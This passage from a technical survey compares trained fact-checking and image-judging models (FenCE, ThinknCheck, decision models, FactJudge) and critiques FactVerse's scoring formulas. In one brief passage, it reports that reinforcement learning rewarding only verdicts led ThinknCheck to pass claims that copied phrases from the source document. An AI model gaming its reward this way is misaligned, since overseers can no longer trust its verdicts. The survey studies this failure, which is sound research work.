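Splitting claims into atomic facts before checking them lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points and raised GPT-4's by 0.3, while requiring two to four times as many checks. Splitting may be more useful for long claims, such as those in AggreFact-CNN, which average 58 words. On these, Hobbs and Hinson's system, which checks the parts of a claim separately and combines three models, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims. One of its three models caught 21 when given each claim whole.

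### Adding written reasons: FenCE and ThinknCheck

MiniCheck returns only a score. For the Apollo claim, a reviewer would see a low score and have to find the wrong date themselves. FenCE was designed to give an explanation as well.

Xie and colleagues started with Llama3-8B-chat, an open eight-billion-parameter model, and public datasets of summaries, answers and dialogue in which people had labelled claims. They had a larger model, Llama-3-70B-chat, write a critique and a label for each claim. They kept the critique if the model's label matched the human one, and discarded the example if it didn't. They kept about 77% of the examples.

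Xie and colleagues also collected more documents. The larger model wrote queries for a search engine, Wikipedia and a database of facts, then judged the claim again using the results. They added the new documents to the training data only if this verdict matched the original human label. A claim that its first document doesn't support may still be true, so a web search could find documents that support it and make the original label wrong. The tools produced usable new documents for 54% of the examples. In a manual check, 43 of 45 critiques and 44 of 45 sets of new documents were accurate.

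The complete FenCE model scored 74.7, the same as MiniCheck, which has a tenth as many parameters. Without the added documents, FenCE scored 73.7. Three of its training datasets are also sources for the two AggreFact sets. This overlap could have given FenCE an advantage on those sets, but it scored well below MiniCheck on AggreFact-CNN (62.1 compared with 69.9).

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied a similar idea to a much smaller model, a version of Gemma3 with one billion parameters compressed to four bits each. The model writes a short rationale and then its verdict. GPT-4o-mini wrote rationales for the 30,400 claims in LLM-AggreFact's development set, which is separate from the test set, and the researchers kept the 24,100 for which GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the human label.

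ThinknCheck scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above the 77.4 of a later MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters. ThinknCheck had an advantage because it trained on claims from the same datasets as the test, while the larger MiniCheck trained on synthetic data. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims that neither model had trained on, ThinknCheck scored 64.7 and the larger MiniCheck scored 50.0, which is no better than guessing. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to ThinknCheck's training data raised its scores to 79.2 on LLM-AggreFact and 66.4 on SciFact.

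### Do the reasons make the verdicts better?

Both groups trained a second version of their model on verdicts alone. The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, without FenCE's extra documents.

| | Before training | Verdict only | Reason and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FenCE, 8 billion parameters | 66.4 | 71.8 | 73.7 |
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion parameters | 55.7 | 57.5 | 78.1 |

Written reasons appear to add 1.9 points in one case and 20.6 in the other. The larger figure probably overstates their contribution, because the verdict-only version of ThinknCheck barely improved on the untrained model despite training on thousands of relevant examples with human-checked labels. MiniCheck's models are even smaller and also learned from verdicts alone, yet they scored between 72.6 and 74.7. On SciFact, the verdict-only ThinknCheck scored 21.7, whereas a model that had simply failed to learn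 the task should score about 50, the level of chance. Something else probably went wrong, perhaps in the format of its answers or in training settings that suited only the longer outputs.

FenCE's 1.9-point gain is more plausible but may also overstate the effect. Xie and colleagues discarded examples on which the larger model disagreed with the human label, which removed many bad labels, but they trained the verdict-only version on the unfiltered data. They suspect that removing bad labels explains part of the improvement on WiCE, where over half the claims are only partly supported. ThinknCheck doesn't have this problem because both of its versions were trained on the same examples.

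Writing out reasons does not help by itself. When Rao and colleagues asked the untrained Gemma3 to reason before answering, its score fell from 55.7 to 51.4. They also applied reinforcement learning to the trained model, rewarding correct verdicts in the right format but not the quality of the reasoning. Its score fell from 78.1 to 74.2, and it began to pass claims that reused phrases from the document. So the benefit seems to depend on having good rationales to imitate. It might come from the extra information these rationales give the model during training, and not from writing before answering. Training a model to give its verdict first and the reason afterwards could test this.

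ThinknCheck was most accurate when its rationales were of medium length. It passed too many claims when its rationales were very short and rejected too many when they were very long, though harder claims probably lead to longer rationales in the first place.

Written reasons probably make a small checker more accurate, by closer to two points than twenty. They clearly make its verdicts easier to review, provided the reasons are right. Both studies manually checked the rationales that larger models had written for training, but a small checker's own explanations could be worse, and a correct verdict can come with a wrong reason.

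### Fine-tuned and prompted checkers in 2026

The top five models on the leaderboard in November 2026 were what their makers call decision models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes these as models that choose among predefined labels and return a probability for each, without generating text. The leader, nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs, has 27 billion parameters and scored 79.45. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3* documents an earlier model in the same line, fine-tuned from the open model Qwen3.5-9B. The success of decision models is another reason to doubt that a checker needs to write out its reasoning.

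The best prompted model does about as well as the best fine-tuned one. Hobbs and Hinson gave an unnamed general frontier model one instruction, and it scored 79.63 on a sample of 2,992 test claims. Kumar and colleagues' prompted judges reached similar scores when given the document. The difference of about 0.2 points between the best prompted and the best fine-tuned model is too small to be meaningful, because the two scores come from different sets of claims and Hobbs and Hinson put the uncertainty in their own score on the full test at about one point either way. Their system, which their company sells, combines this frontier model with two decision models and scored 79.51.

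Progress has also been slow. In 2024, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck already scored 77.4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best prompted model in Rao and colleagues' comparison, scored 77.2. Some of the remaining errors may be in the human labels. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the leading systems of 2026 still score about 60.

The difference in cost is much larger. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial decision model, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the development set.

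| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3 | 23.2% | $0.048 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8 | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1 | 13.1% | $10.70 |

GPT-6 Astra at low effort cost 187 times as much as Jev and had nearly the same balanced accuracy. The test used so few claims that the true difference in accuracy could be around five points in either direction. The same version of Jev scores 78.7 on the leaderboard, so the choice of claims and instructions can affect the score more than the choice among leading models. The high-effort setting added little accuracy, but the model was told in the prompt not to write out any reasoning and used few hidden reasoning tokens.

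Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, and GPT-6 Astra at low effort passed 28. Hobbs and Hinson found the same tendency. Their two decision models kept about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, whereas both figures were about 80% for the general model. Someone who mainly wants to stop false statements might reasonably pay for the general model, although a stricter cut-off on a decision model's probabilities could narrow the gap at no extra cost.

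Fine-tuned checkers look best on data similar to their training data. In *InFi-Check* (2026), two fine-tuned models scored between 93 and 94 on the test set released with their training data, while a prompted GPT-4o scored 90. An average over many datasets can also hide large differences. *MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups run on their own computers, uses the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck so that data can stay on site. *MuninAI* first tested MiniCheck on 120 responses from RAGTruth, measuring how often it scored a good response above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. MiniCheck reached 0.950 on question answering, the task it was needed for, but only 0.708 and 0.723 on RAGTruth's other two tasks.

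## Training a judge to check images and illustrated text

Researchers can make training pairs for a text checker by having a language model write documents and then deleting sentences from them. Illustrated answers are harder to prepare because an error can be in the words, the picture, or how the two fit together. In the choking answer, the instruction to "place your fists against the position shown in the picture" is correct only if the picture shows the right position.

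Shan and colleagues trained FactJudge on answers of this kind and published most of the recipe.

### The FactVerse questions

FactVerse has 3,000 items, 2,000 in English and 1,000 in Chinese, with 750 for each of four tasks:

- Entity questions ask for a description and pictures of a person, place or thing. One asks for the Brandenburg Gate today and as it looked through the Berlin Wall in 1961.
- Mechanism questions ask how something works, such as a hydroelectric power station. The diagram must have the right parts and show the flow in the right direction.
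- Procedure questions ask for illustrated steps in the correct order, as in changing a tyre or helping someone who is choking.
- Data questions ask for an analysis and a chart, such as a pie chart of how much each greenhouse gas contributed to warming in 2023.

Twelve master's and doctoral students in science and engineering collected the material for FactVerse from sources such as Wikipedia, wikiHow and Our World in Data. Each item has a reference answer and asks for a set number of pictures, so a generator can't substitute text for them. When two annotators disagreed and a senior expert could not resolve the ambiguity, the team discarded the item. Discarding these items makes scoring cleaner but leaves FactVerse with few questions on which informed people disagree.

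### Where the 8,000 training examples came from

The training data for FactJudge came together in three steps:

1. Shan and colleagues collected answers from generators such as Anole, Show-o and Emu3, which are open models that produce both text and images. These answers contain mistakes that generators make naturally.
2. Some types of error were rare in those answers. The researchers used an image model from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to produce more of them. The errors they wanted to cover included wrong entities, reversed causes and effects, and steps in the wrong order.
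3. Experts checked all 8,000 examples. Each has a quality score and a detailed explanation of what is wrong.

About 20% of the examples are perfect and score 10. Another 40% have minor errors and score from 5 to 9, and the remaining 40% have severe errors, such as altered data or a reversed causal chain, and score from 0 to 4. If the scores are spread evenly within each band, each score from 0 to 9 has about 640 examples, and a score of 10 has about 1,600.

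A fairly even mix of scores matters because a judge can otherwise do well in training by guessing the most common one. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, had this problem with T2I-Eval, a dataset of 14,000 images that GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. Nearly 43% of the images had a score of 9, so the researchers duplicated examples with rarer scores until all scores were equally common. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between their judge and human raters was 0.58 with balancing and 0.48 without it. The unbalanced version also lacked a second kind of balancing, between the sub-tasks in the training data, so balancing the scores may not account for the whole difference.

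The band for minor errors in FactJudge's data includes "slight stylistic deviations", so an answer can lose a point or more for something that isn't a factual error.

A bigger concern is that Shan and colleagues do not specify where the 1,600 perfect examples came from. Anole, Show-o and Emu3 probably supplied few of them, since their images average below 25 out of 100 on the benchmark. If most of the perfect examples are real photographs and human-made diagrams, while most of the flawed ones come from generators, FactJudge could learn to give lower scores to anything that looks generated. MiniCheck's training data avoided a similar shortcut by pairing one claim with two nearly identical documents. An equivalent for FactJudge would be two pictures from the same generator that differ only in the position of the rescuer's hands.

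### Low-rank adaptation in fewer than 200 updates

FactJudge starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, whose eight billion weights are mostly arranged in large matrices. Changing all of them takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B converts those numbers into a change in the layer's output. The constant α scales this change.

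FactJudge uses r = 64 and α = 16, so the scaling factor α/r is 16/64 = 0.25. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. The corresponding B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288, about 3% as many. B normally starts as all zeros, so the judge initially behaves exactly like the base model.

Shan and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 128, meaning that the program makes one update for every 128 examples. The number of updates is therefore

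8,000 × 3 / 128 = 187.5

or about 188. The whole run took about four hours on four A100 processors.

This is light training. The learning rate peaks at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and then falls along a cosine curve, so it averages about half its peak. The optimizer, AdamW, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so over 188 updates an entry in B can move about 0.002 from zero. Small changes across many layers can still alter a model's behaviour considerably, but a run this short seems better suited to adjusting how strictly a model scores and which errors it looks for than to adding many new facts. Most of the information FactJudge uses about hydroelectric stations or fiddler crabs presumably comes from Qwen3-VL-8B and from the reference answer in the prompt.

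The maximum length of a training example was 2,048 tokens, which is tight for illustrated answers. The published scoring prompt for entity questions is roughly 1,000 tokens long without an answer. Qwen3-VL uses about one token for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a square picture 1,024 pixels wide needs about 1,000 more. One FactVerse item asks for five screenshots. If training used prompts like the published ones, the researchers must have shrunk the pictures a great deal or replaced them with descriptions. This makes it more important to know whether FactJudge sees the pictures themselves, which is unclear from the published prompts.

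### Three scores from one prompt

A single prompt asks FactJudge for three scores, each with its reasoning:

| What the judge compares | Scale |
|---|---|
| Images with the reference answer | 0 to 10 |
| Text with the reference answer | 1 to 5 |
| Text with the images | 1 to 5 |

Shan and colleagues argue that scoring text and images separately would miss errors that depend on both. The choking answer supports this, since a judge that read only the text could not tell where the reader would put their fists. But a judge that scores both together may mark down good text because a picture is wrong. To measure this, one could take text that does not refer to its pictures, replace a wrong picture with a correct one, and check whether the text score changes.

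Each of the four tasks has its own version of the prompt. The version for data questions tells the judge to check whether bar heights match the reference values. The version for procedures tells it to check, among other things, whether a handbag that someone carries in step 1 has vanished by step 2. The procedures prompt reserves image scores of 0 and 1 for severe inconsistency and for major errors with a very high risk. The choking answer got 3 for its images, which seems lenient given that Shan and colleagues describe the error as dangerous.

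FactJudge was trained to write its reasoning before its score, so that the score could take the reasoning into account. However, the output template in the published prompts puts each score before its reasoning. Because language models write from left to right, a model that followed this template exactly would choose the image score before writing any reasoning. It would choose the text score after reasoning about the image but before reasoning about the text. Perhaps FactJudge reasons before it fills in the template, or its training examples used a different order. Running it with both orders would show how much the order matters.

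Training on explanations and scores together can also make the scores less accurate. As with text checkers, an explanation has many more tokens than a score, so it dominates the training loss. Tu and colleagues addressed this by using separate training examples for writing an explanation and for giving a score when provided with the explanation. When they instead trained the model to give both in a single output, Spearman's rho fell from 0.58 to 0.48. Their judge scores how well an image matches its prompt and how it looks, but the problem isn't specific to those criteria.

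They also found that a judge may repeat the prompt instead of reporting what is in the image. If the prompt asks for a black cat and the judge has to check the cat's colour, it may answer "black" whatever the picture shows. To avoid this, they had GPT-4o answer questions about the image first and compare the answers with the prompt in a later step. Merging the two steps reduced rho from 0.50 to 0.40 on 150 examples. FactJudge gets everything in one prompt, including the reference answer, so if that answer places the hands above the belly button, FactJudge might report them there even when the image shows them elsewhere.

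### Generators that supplied training data and are also ranked

FactVerse ranks ten systems by the average of five scores. FactJudge determines all of the image score and half of two others, so 40% of the average depends on it. The ten systems include Anole, Show-o and Emu3, the models whose errors FactJudge was trained on.

This overlap could put the three models at a disadvantage. FactJudge may have learned to associate the look of their images with low scores, and would then mark down even their correct images. It was also trained on their typical mistakes, so it may miss mistakes that are more typical of other systems and score those systems too high.

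A rough check is to compare the three models that Shan and colleagues name as sources of training data with two similar models they do not name, Vila-U and VARGPT. In the published results, FactJudge's image scores average 20.4 out of 100 for the named models and 21.4 for the other two. A separate part of the evaluation, which uses questions about the images instead of FactJudge, gives averages of 23.0 and 23.1. The named models therefore trail by about 0.9 points more under FactJudge. This is evidence against a large penalty but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because there are only five models and the list of training sources may be incomplete.

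A better test would compare FactJudge with experts separately for each generator g:

bias(g) = average of (judge's score − expert's score) over answers from g

If the overlap does no harm, this figure should be about the same for generators inside and outside the training data. A judge can order most answers correctly while scoring one generator's answers two points too low, so a high overall correlation with human scores would not rule out harm. If a gap appeared, the researchers could retrain FactJudge without Anole's examples and score Anole again, then do the same for Show-o and Emu3. Each run would take only four hours.

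Gemini 2.5 appears in the ranking twice, once as an agent with search and other tools and once as the writer of text for images made by another model, FLUX. A Gemini image model drew the deliberate errors in the training data, so FactJudge may have learned to associate Gemini's visual style with errors. This would mainly hurt the agent, assuming its images come from the same or a similar model. The same image model also produced the pictures for under 5% of FactVerse items, which people then checked. On those items, Gemini's way of drawing a diagram could be an advantage.

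Even a modest bias could change which system ranks first. GPT-5 leads the Gemini agent by 67.6 to 66.8, and a difference of about four points in the image score alone would close that gap. Researchers could test for bias by comparing the scores FactJudge gives to pictures from Gemini and from other generators, using only pictures that experts have confirmed are correct. If the scores differ, retraining FactJudge on another model's drawings of the same deliberate errors would show whether the training data caused the difference.

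Two other overlaps need the same checks. Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger model from FactJudge's own family, writes the text for one of the ranked systems, and a judge may favour text that resembles what it would write. The generators' errors also came from a "FactVerse training set", but Shan and colleagues describe no training portion separate from the 3,000 benchmark items. If the training set and the benchmark share questions, FactJudge may have already seen an expert's score for, say, Emu3's answer to a benchmark question. Its agreement with people would then be higher than on new questions. Comparing its agreement on questions inside and outside the training data would test for this.

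### Image judges with other targets

Most trained image judges have a different main purpose from FactJudge. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Q-Judger to score images by the standards of professional artists. *T2I-Eval-R1* (Ma, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge of how well an image matches its prompt and how good it looks. *UFEval* (Hong, Ying and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to compare two answers on a chosen aspect.

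| Judge | Training data | What training rewards | Output | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactJudge | 8,000 expert-checked examples | Reproducing explanations and scores | Three scores with reasons | Facts |
| Q-Judger | Over 130,000 prompt–image pairs | Matching experts' scores | 56 separate scores | Quality, style and prompt match, with some facts |
| T2I-Eval-R1 | 36,000 image scores and about 35,000 image pairs | Scores close to the reference score | Reasons, then a score or preference | Prompt match and appearance |
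| UFEval | About 255,000 labels on pairs of answers | Reproducing feedback and verdicts | Feedback and a preference | Many aspects, a few of them factual |

Q-Judger starts from Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than three times the size of FactJudge's base model. Eighty annotators with art-school degrees scored the training images without knowing which generator had made them, and at least three annotators reviewed each image. Each criterion gets 0 for a clear defect, 1 for a pass, 2 for excellence, or "not applicable". Some criteria test factual accuracy, such as whether animals, objects and information graphics are true to life. But Q-Judger receives only the prompt, the image and the rubric, with no reference answer, so it has to rely on facts learned in training. A well-drawn picture of a rescue could pass on nearly all 56 criteria even if the hands were in the wrong place.

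Li and colleagues also balanced the training images across generators, which should make it harder for the judge to use a generator's style as a shortcut. Q-Judger has an overlap of its own, since it ranks three of the Qwen team's image generators, but comparing its rankings with those of human experts shows no consistent favouritism towards them. Of 18 generators, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro came fifth with both the judge and the experts. Qwen Image 2512 came twelfth with the judge and eighth with the experts, while the original Qwen Image came sixteenth with the judge and seventeenth with the experts.

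T2I-Eval-R1 avoids the need for written explanations in the training data. When a model learns by imitation and the reference score is 7, an answer of 8 counts as just as wrong as an answer of 3. Ma and colleagues instead have the model produce eight outputs for each example, each with its own reasoning and score, and reward every output according to its distance from the reference:

reward = 1 − 2 × |score − reference| / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

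Suppose the reference score is 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the group has only four outputs, with scores of 8, 7, 5 and 3. Their rewards are 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.65. Training makes the outputs with scores of 8 and 7 more likely, because their rewards are above average, and makes the other two less likely. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the 8 would count as a failure along with the 3. When Ma and colleagues tried that version, Spearman's rho with human scores fell from about 0.58 to 0.47.

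FactJudge's expert scores would work with this method too. But the reward depends only on the final score, so the judge could still reach the right score through a false explanation. A larger model also still influences the training, because the single-image scores come from T2I-Eval, where GPT-4o assigned them. The preferences between pairs of images come from people.

For single images, T2I-Eval-R1 judges whether things look realistic and whether their attributes and relationships match the prompt. These criteria do not cover where a rescuer's hands belong unless the prompt mentions it. The instructions for judging pairs of images go slightly further, treating a unicorn with several horns or a Spider-Man with more than two legs as an error even if the prompt does not mention horns or legs.

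UFEval is closest to FactJudge in the content it handles, because its training data includes illustrated instructions from wikiHow. Hong and colleagues organized 112 aspects of quality, including fluency, engagement, accuracy and hallucination, into a tree and fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B to compare two answers on one aspect at a time. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels, so on factual aspects UFEval mostly learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments of correctness. It also judges only which answer is better on an aspect, not whether either answer is correct.

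Their experiments suggest that a judge gets better at assessing images when it is also trained on related tasks. A version trained only on image-generation examples agreed with people on 46.6% of comparisons in GenAI-Bench, a test of generated images, counting ties. Adding examples in which the judge assessed captions and answers about existing images raised this to 52.5%. The combined training set was presumably larger, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples rather than the variety of tasks.

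## Turning a raw score into a reported number

FactJudge returns three ratings for each illustrated answer, but FactVerse reports five scores from 0 to 100 and their average. Fixed formulas convert the ratings and combine two of them with measures from other tools. The details of these formulas affect what a published figure such as GPT-5's 67.6 means, and sometimes which generator scores higher.

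### FactVerse's five formulas

Shan and colleagues calculate five scores. The image rating runs from 0 to 10, and the ratings for text and synergy (the fit between text and images) run from 1 to 5.

- image score = 10 × image rating
- text score = ½ × (20 × text rating) + ½ × (100 × entity recall)
- question score = 100 × (questions answered correctly / all questions)
- synergy score = ½ × (100 × CLIP similarity) + ½ × (20 × synergy rating)
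- format score = 100 × (format rules met / all format rules)

The overall score is the plain mean of the five.

Entity recall is the share of key names and terms in the reference answer that also appear in the generated text. If the key terms for a choking rescue are "fist", "belly button", "inward" and "upward", and the text contains three of them, recall is 0.75. The score does not depend on what the text says about the terms. The instruction "place your fist well above the belly button, on the breastbone" gets credit for two of the four, even though that is the wrong position for abdominal thrusts.

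For the question score, Shan and colleagues turned facts in the reference answer into questions with known answers. A vision-language model answers these questions from the generated content. All questions count equally, so an answer with two questions, the number shown for the choking example, can score only 0, 50 or 100.

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. It converts an image and a text into two vectors, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the image and text match. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens of text, so FactVerse gives it the key terms of an answer rather than the whole answer. The format rules mainly check whether the answer has the requested number of pictures.

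On a scale of 0 to 10, the choking answer scored 3 for its images, 4 for text, 0 for the questions, 6 for synergy and 10 for format. The sum is 23 and the mean is 4.6. The format score, given for having the right number of pictures, contributed 2.0 of those 4.6 points. Without it, the mean would be 3.25.

### A floor under the text score

Multiplying a rating from 1 to 5 by 20 gives a number from 20 to 100. Even a text that is incoherent, irrelevant or full of major errors, or a procedure that includes dangerous steps, gets 20.

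Suppose a text is rated 1 but mentions 80% of the key terms. Its text score is ½ × 20 + ½ × 80 = 50. The alternative formula

100 × (rating − 1) / 4

converts a rating of 1 to 0 and a rating of 5 to 100. With it, the same text would score 40. The difference is 10 points at a rating of 1, 5 points at a rating of 3, and nothing at a rating of 5. The floor therefore helps the worst texts most and makes the gap between weak and strong generators look smaller.

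*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of answer accuracy in which the judge gives a score of 0, 2 or 4 and the program divides it by 4, so a completely wrong answer scores 0.

### A ceiling on the synergy score

A cosine can in theory reach 1, but CLIP's cosines for images and captions are much lower. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports values generally between about 0 and 0.4, and never a negative one. The paper therefore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread the values over roughly 0 to 1. According to *Faster Diffusion* (2023), some researchers apply this factor and others don't, so similar images can have a published score of about 0.75 or about 0.3.

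FactVerse's formula, as printed, uses the plain cosine. With a perfect synergy rating, a cosine of 0.4 gives a score of ½ × 40 + ½ × 100 = 70, and a more typical cosine of 0.3 gives 65. A generator whose pictures and text agree perfectly would therefore appear to lose about a third of the available points.

The published results don't fit this formula well. GPT-5 scored 69.0 for synergy on data questions. That would require an average cosine of 0.38 even if FactJudge rated every GPT-5 answer a 5, and 0.48 if the average rating was 4.5. Anole scored 15.0 on the same questions. Since the rating contributes at least 10 points, Anole's average cosine could be no higher than 0.10. The program may have applied the factor of 2.5 after all, which would make GPT-5's score unremarkable. It may also have given zero to answers with missing pictures, which would explain Anole's score.

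This uncertainty also makes single scores hard to interpret. The choking answer's 6 out of 10 for synergy could come from a FactJudge rating of 5 and a plain cosine of 0.20, or from a rating of 3 and a cosine of 0.24 multiplied by 2.5. A rating of 3 means a considerable mismatch between text and picture, while a 5 means they agree perfectly, which they do here because the text tells the reader to copy the hand position shown.

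CLIP similarity is also a weak test of facts. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on captions in which one noun had been swapped for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and it gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. But a picture of fists on the breastbone shows the same people and hands as a correct picture, so a list of key terms would probably fit both about equally well.

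### Rescaling changes weights but not order

A linear rescaling replaces each score s with a × s + b, where a is positive. This keeps the answers in the same order, so rank correlations cannot change. Multiplying the image rating by 10 or removing the floor from the text rating does not affect how well that rating, taken alone, agrees with people's ordering.

The order can change once the evaluator adds the rescaled score to something else. Take two answers that differ in CLIP cosine and in synergy rating:

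| | Cosine | Rating | Synergy score, plain cosine | Synergy score, cosine × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.35 | 3 | 47.5 | 73.75 |
| Answer B | 0.25 | 4 | 52.5 | 71.25 |

Rescaling the cosine changes the winner from B to A. Both formulas give each part a weight of one half, but a part influences the ranking only as far as its values vary. Plain cosines between 0 and 0.4 can move the synergy score by 20 points, while ratings between 1 and 5 can move it by 40. Multiplying the cosine by 2.5 raises its effect to 50 points, so CLIP then has more influence than FactJudge.

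Hessel and colleagues accounted for this in a version of CLIPScore that also compares a caption with reference captions. Without the factor of 2.5, the two comparisons would have very different ranges. They caution that the factor fits only the version of CLIP they used, because other versions may produce a different spread of cosines.

### What goes into the average

Format compliance makes up a fifth of FactVerse's overall score, as much as the factual accuracy of the images. It contributes 15.3 of Anole's 39.6 points. It also narrows GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o paired with the image generator DALL-E 3 from almost 15 points to 9.8, because GPT-5 follows format rules less reliably (87.4 versus 97.5). But removing the format check barely changes how well FactVerse's rankings match human ones.

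The floor, the ceiling and the format score together limit the range of the average. An answer that meets all the format rules but fails at everything else gets 10 for text, at least 10 for synergy and 100 for format, for an average of at least 24. With plain cosines of up to 0.4, a perfect answer gets 94. An overall score of 50 is therefore below the middle of the usable range.

In the main results table, the printed averages for the five models that produce text and images within a single network (Anole, Emu3, Vila-U, Show-o and VARGPT) are about one point lower than the mean of their five scores. For example, Anole's scores average 40.6, but its printed average is 39.6. The other five systems don't have this gap.

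The question scores seem to be the cause. Anole's average question score is 16.1 in the separate results for the four tasks but 21.1 in the main table. The difference is exactly 5.0 for all five models, and a fifth of that is the missing point. The printed averages therefore match the separate results, and the five question scores in the main table are probably too high. Correcting them doesn't change the order of the five models, but it narrows the gap between Emu3 and the weakest of the systems that pair a language model with an image generator from 10.1 points to 5.1.

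### What the rubric says a score means

Rescaling cannot correct a rating that was too generous, and the rubric determines how generous the ratings are. FactVerse's rubric for data questions gives 4 or 5 out of 10 to a chart that contradicts the data, for instance by showing an increase where there was a decrease. The reported image score is then 40 or 50, which a reader might take to mean the chart is half correct, although its main message is the opposite of the truth. The experts who scored FactJudge's training data gave severe errors, such as altered data, scores from 0 to 4, so FactJudge may have learned a stricter standard than its prompt describes.

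The same number also means different things in different tasks. In the rubric for entities, a recognizable subject with significant anatomical errors gets 6 or 7. Shan and colleagues describe one failure that could get this score, a picture of a fiddler crab with two equal claws, although the animal is known for its very unequal ones. In the rubric for procedures, pictures get 6 or 7 if they show each step correctly but the person's face changes. FactVerse averages these ratings as if they were on one scale.

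Under a rule for dangerous procedures, an answer's image score drops to the lowest possible value if the answer includes steps that medicine or engineering explicitly advises against. The choking answer got 3, so the rule was evidently not applied. One possible reason is that Shan and colleagues describe the rule as a task for expert annotators, and FactJudge's prompt contains only a weaker version. Another is that chest thrusts are correct for some patients, although they are wrong as the standard method, so they may not count as explicitly advised against.

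Applying the rule would have lowered the overall score only from 4.6 to 4.0, because the image score is just one of the five scores averaged. Suppose another answer has perfect text and format scores, passes 80% of its questions and scores 60 for synergy, but one picture shows a dangerous step. The rule would set its image score to 0, yet its average would still be 68, slightly above GPT-5's average on the benchmark. The rule would have to cap the overall score to work as a veto.

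### Scores from token probabilities

A judge that outputs "4" may have assigned nearly all of the probability to 4, or only slightly more to 4 than to 3. The output alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the probabilities assigned to the possible scores do.

For a yes-or-no question, the raw score is again the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", with variants such as "Yes" and "yes" counted together. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this score as its main baseline and leaves out the plain verdict, because a bare "yes" or "no" produces many ties and discards most of the ranking information. The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial services return only for the 20 most likely tokens.

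VQAScore, the best-known version for images, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" to the question "Does this image show {prompt}?" An evaluator could test a fact the same way by replacing the prompt with a description such as "fists just above the belly button".

For a rating scale, the equivalent is the expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities:

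expected rating = Σ (rating × probability of that rating)

Suppose a judge scores two texts from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives probabilities of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. For the second, it gives 0.1 to a 2, 0.35 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.05 to a 5. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.2 and 3.5, so reporting only the most likely rating hides the difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent comparisons between scores.

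Expected ratings are usually more accurate than the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two in 120 cases and found expected ratings more accurate in 92. They also did better in 30 of 40 cases when the judge did not write out its reasoning first, probably because a model that has just written reasoning that supports a 4 puts nearly all the probability on 4, so averaging adds little.

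FactJudge is small enough that an evaluator can run it and read its token probabilities, but its published formulas use only the written ratings. If it follows its output template, it gives the image rating before any reasoning, so the probabilities at that point may still reflect uncertainty. Some models write a rating of 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" covers both a rating of 1 and the start of a 10.

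Written ratings can also change from run to run. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that FactJudge was fine-tuned from, five times on the same generated and edited images. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.52 to 0.73 when the model scored images separately and 0.66 to 0.86 when it compared them in pairs. Fine-tuning may have made FactJudge more consistent. If not, averaging several runs would help, as would using the expected rating, which approximates the average of many runs from a single run.

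### Which scale to use

The choice of scale affects how well judges agree with people, though developers often choose between 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 by habit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six general models score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike a rank correlation, falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other.

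| Scale | All 150 items | TruthfulQA items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.565 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.476 |

TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common misconceptions, is the benchmark closest to factual judging. There, the 0-to-10 scale, which FactVerse uses for images, did worst in both columns. The number of steps can't explain this, because raters could use fractions on every scale. However, TruthfulQA contributed only 25 items, and the 0-to-10 scale did best on MT-Bench, which also contributed 25.

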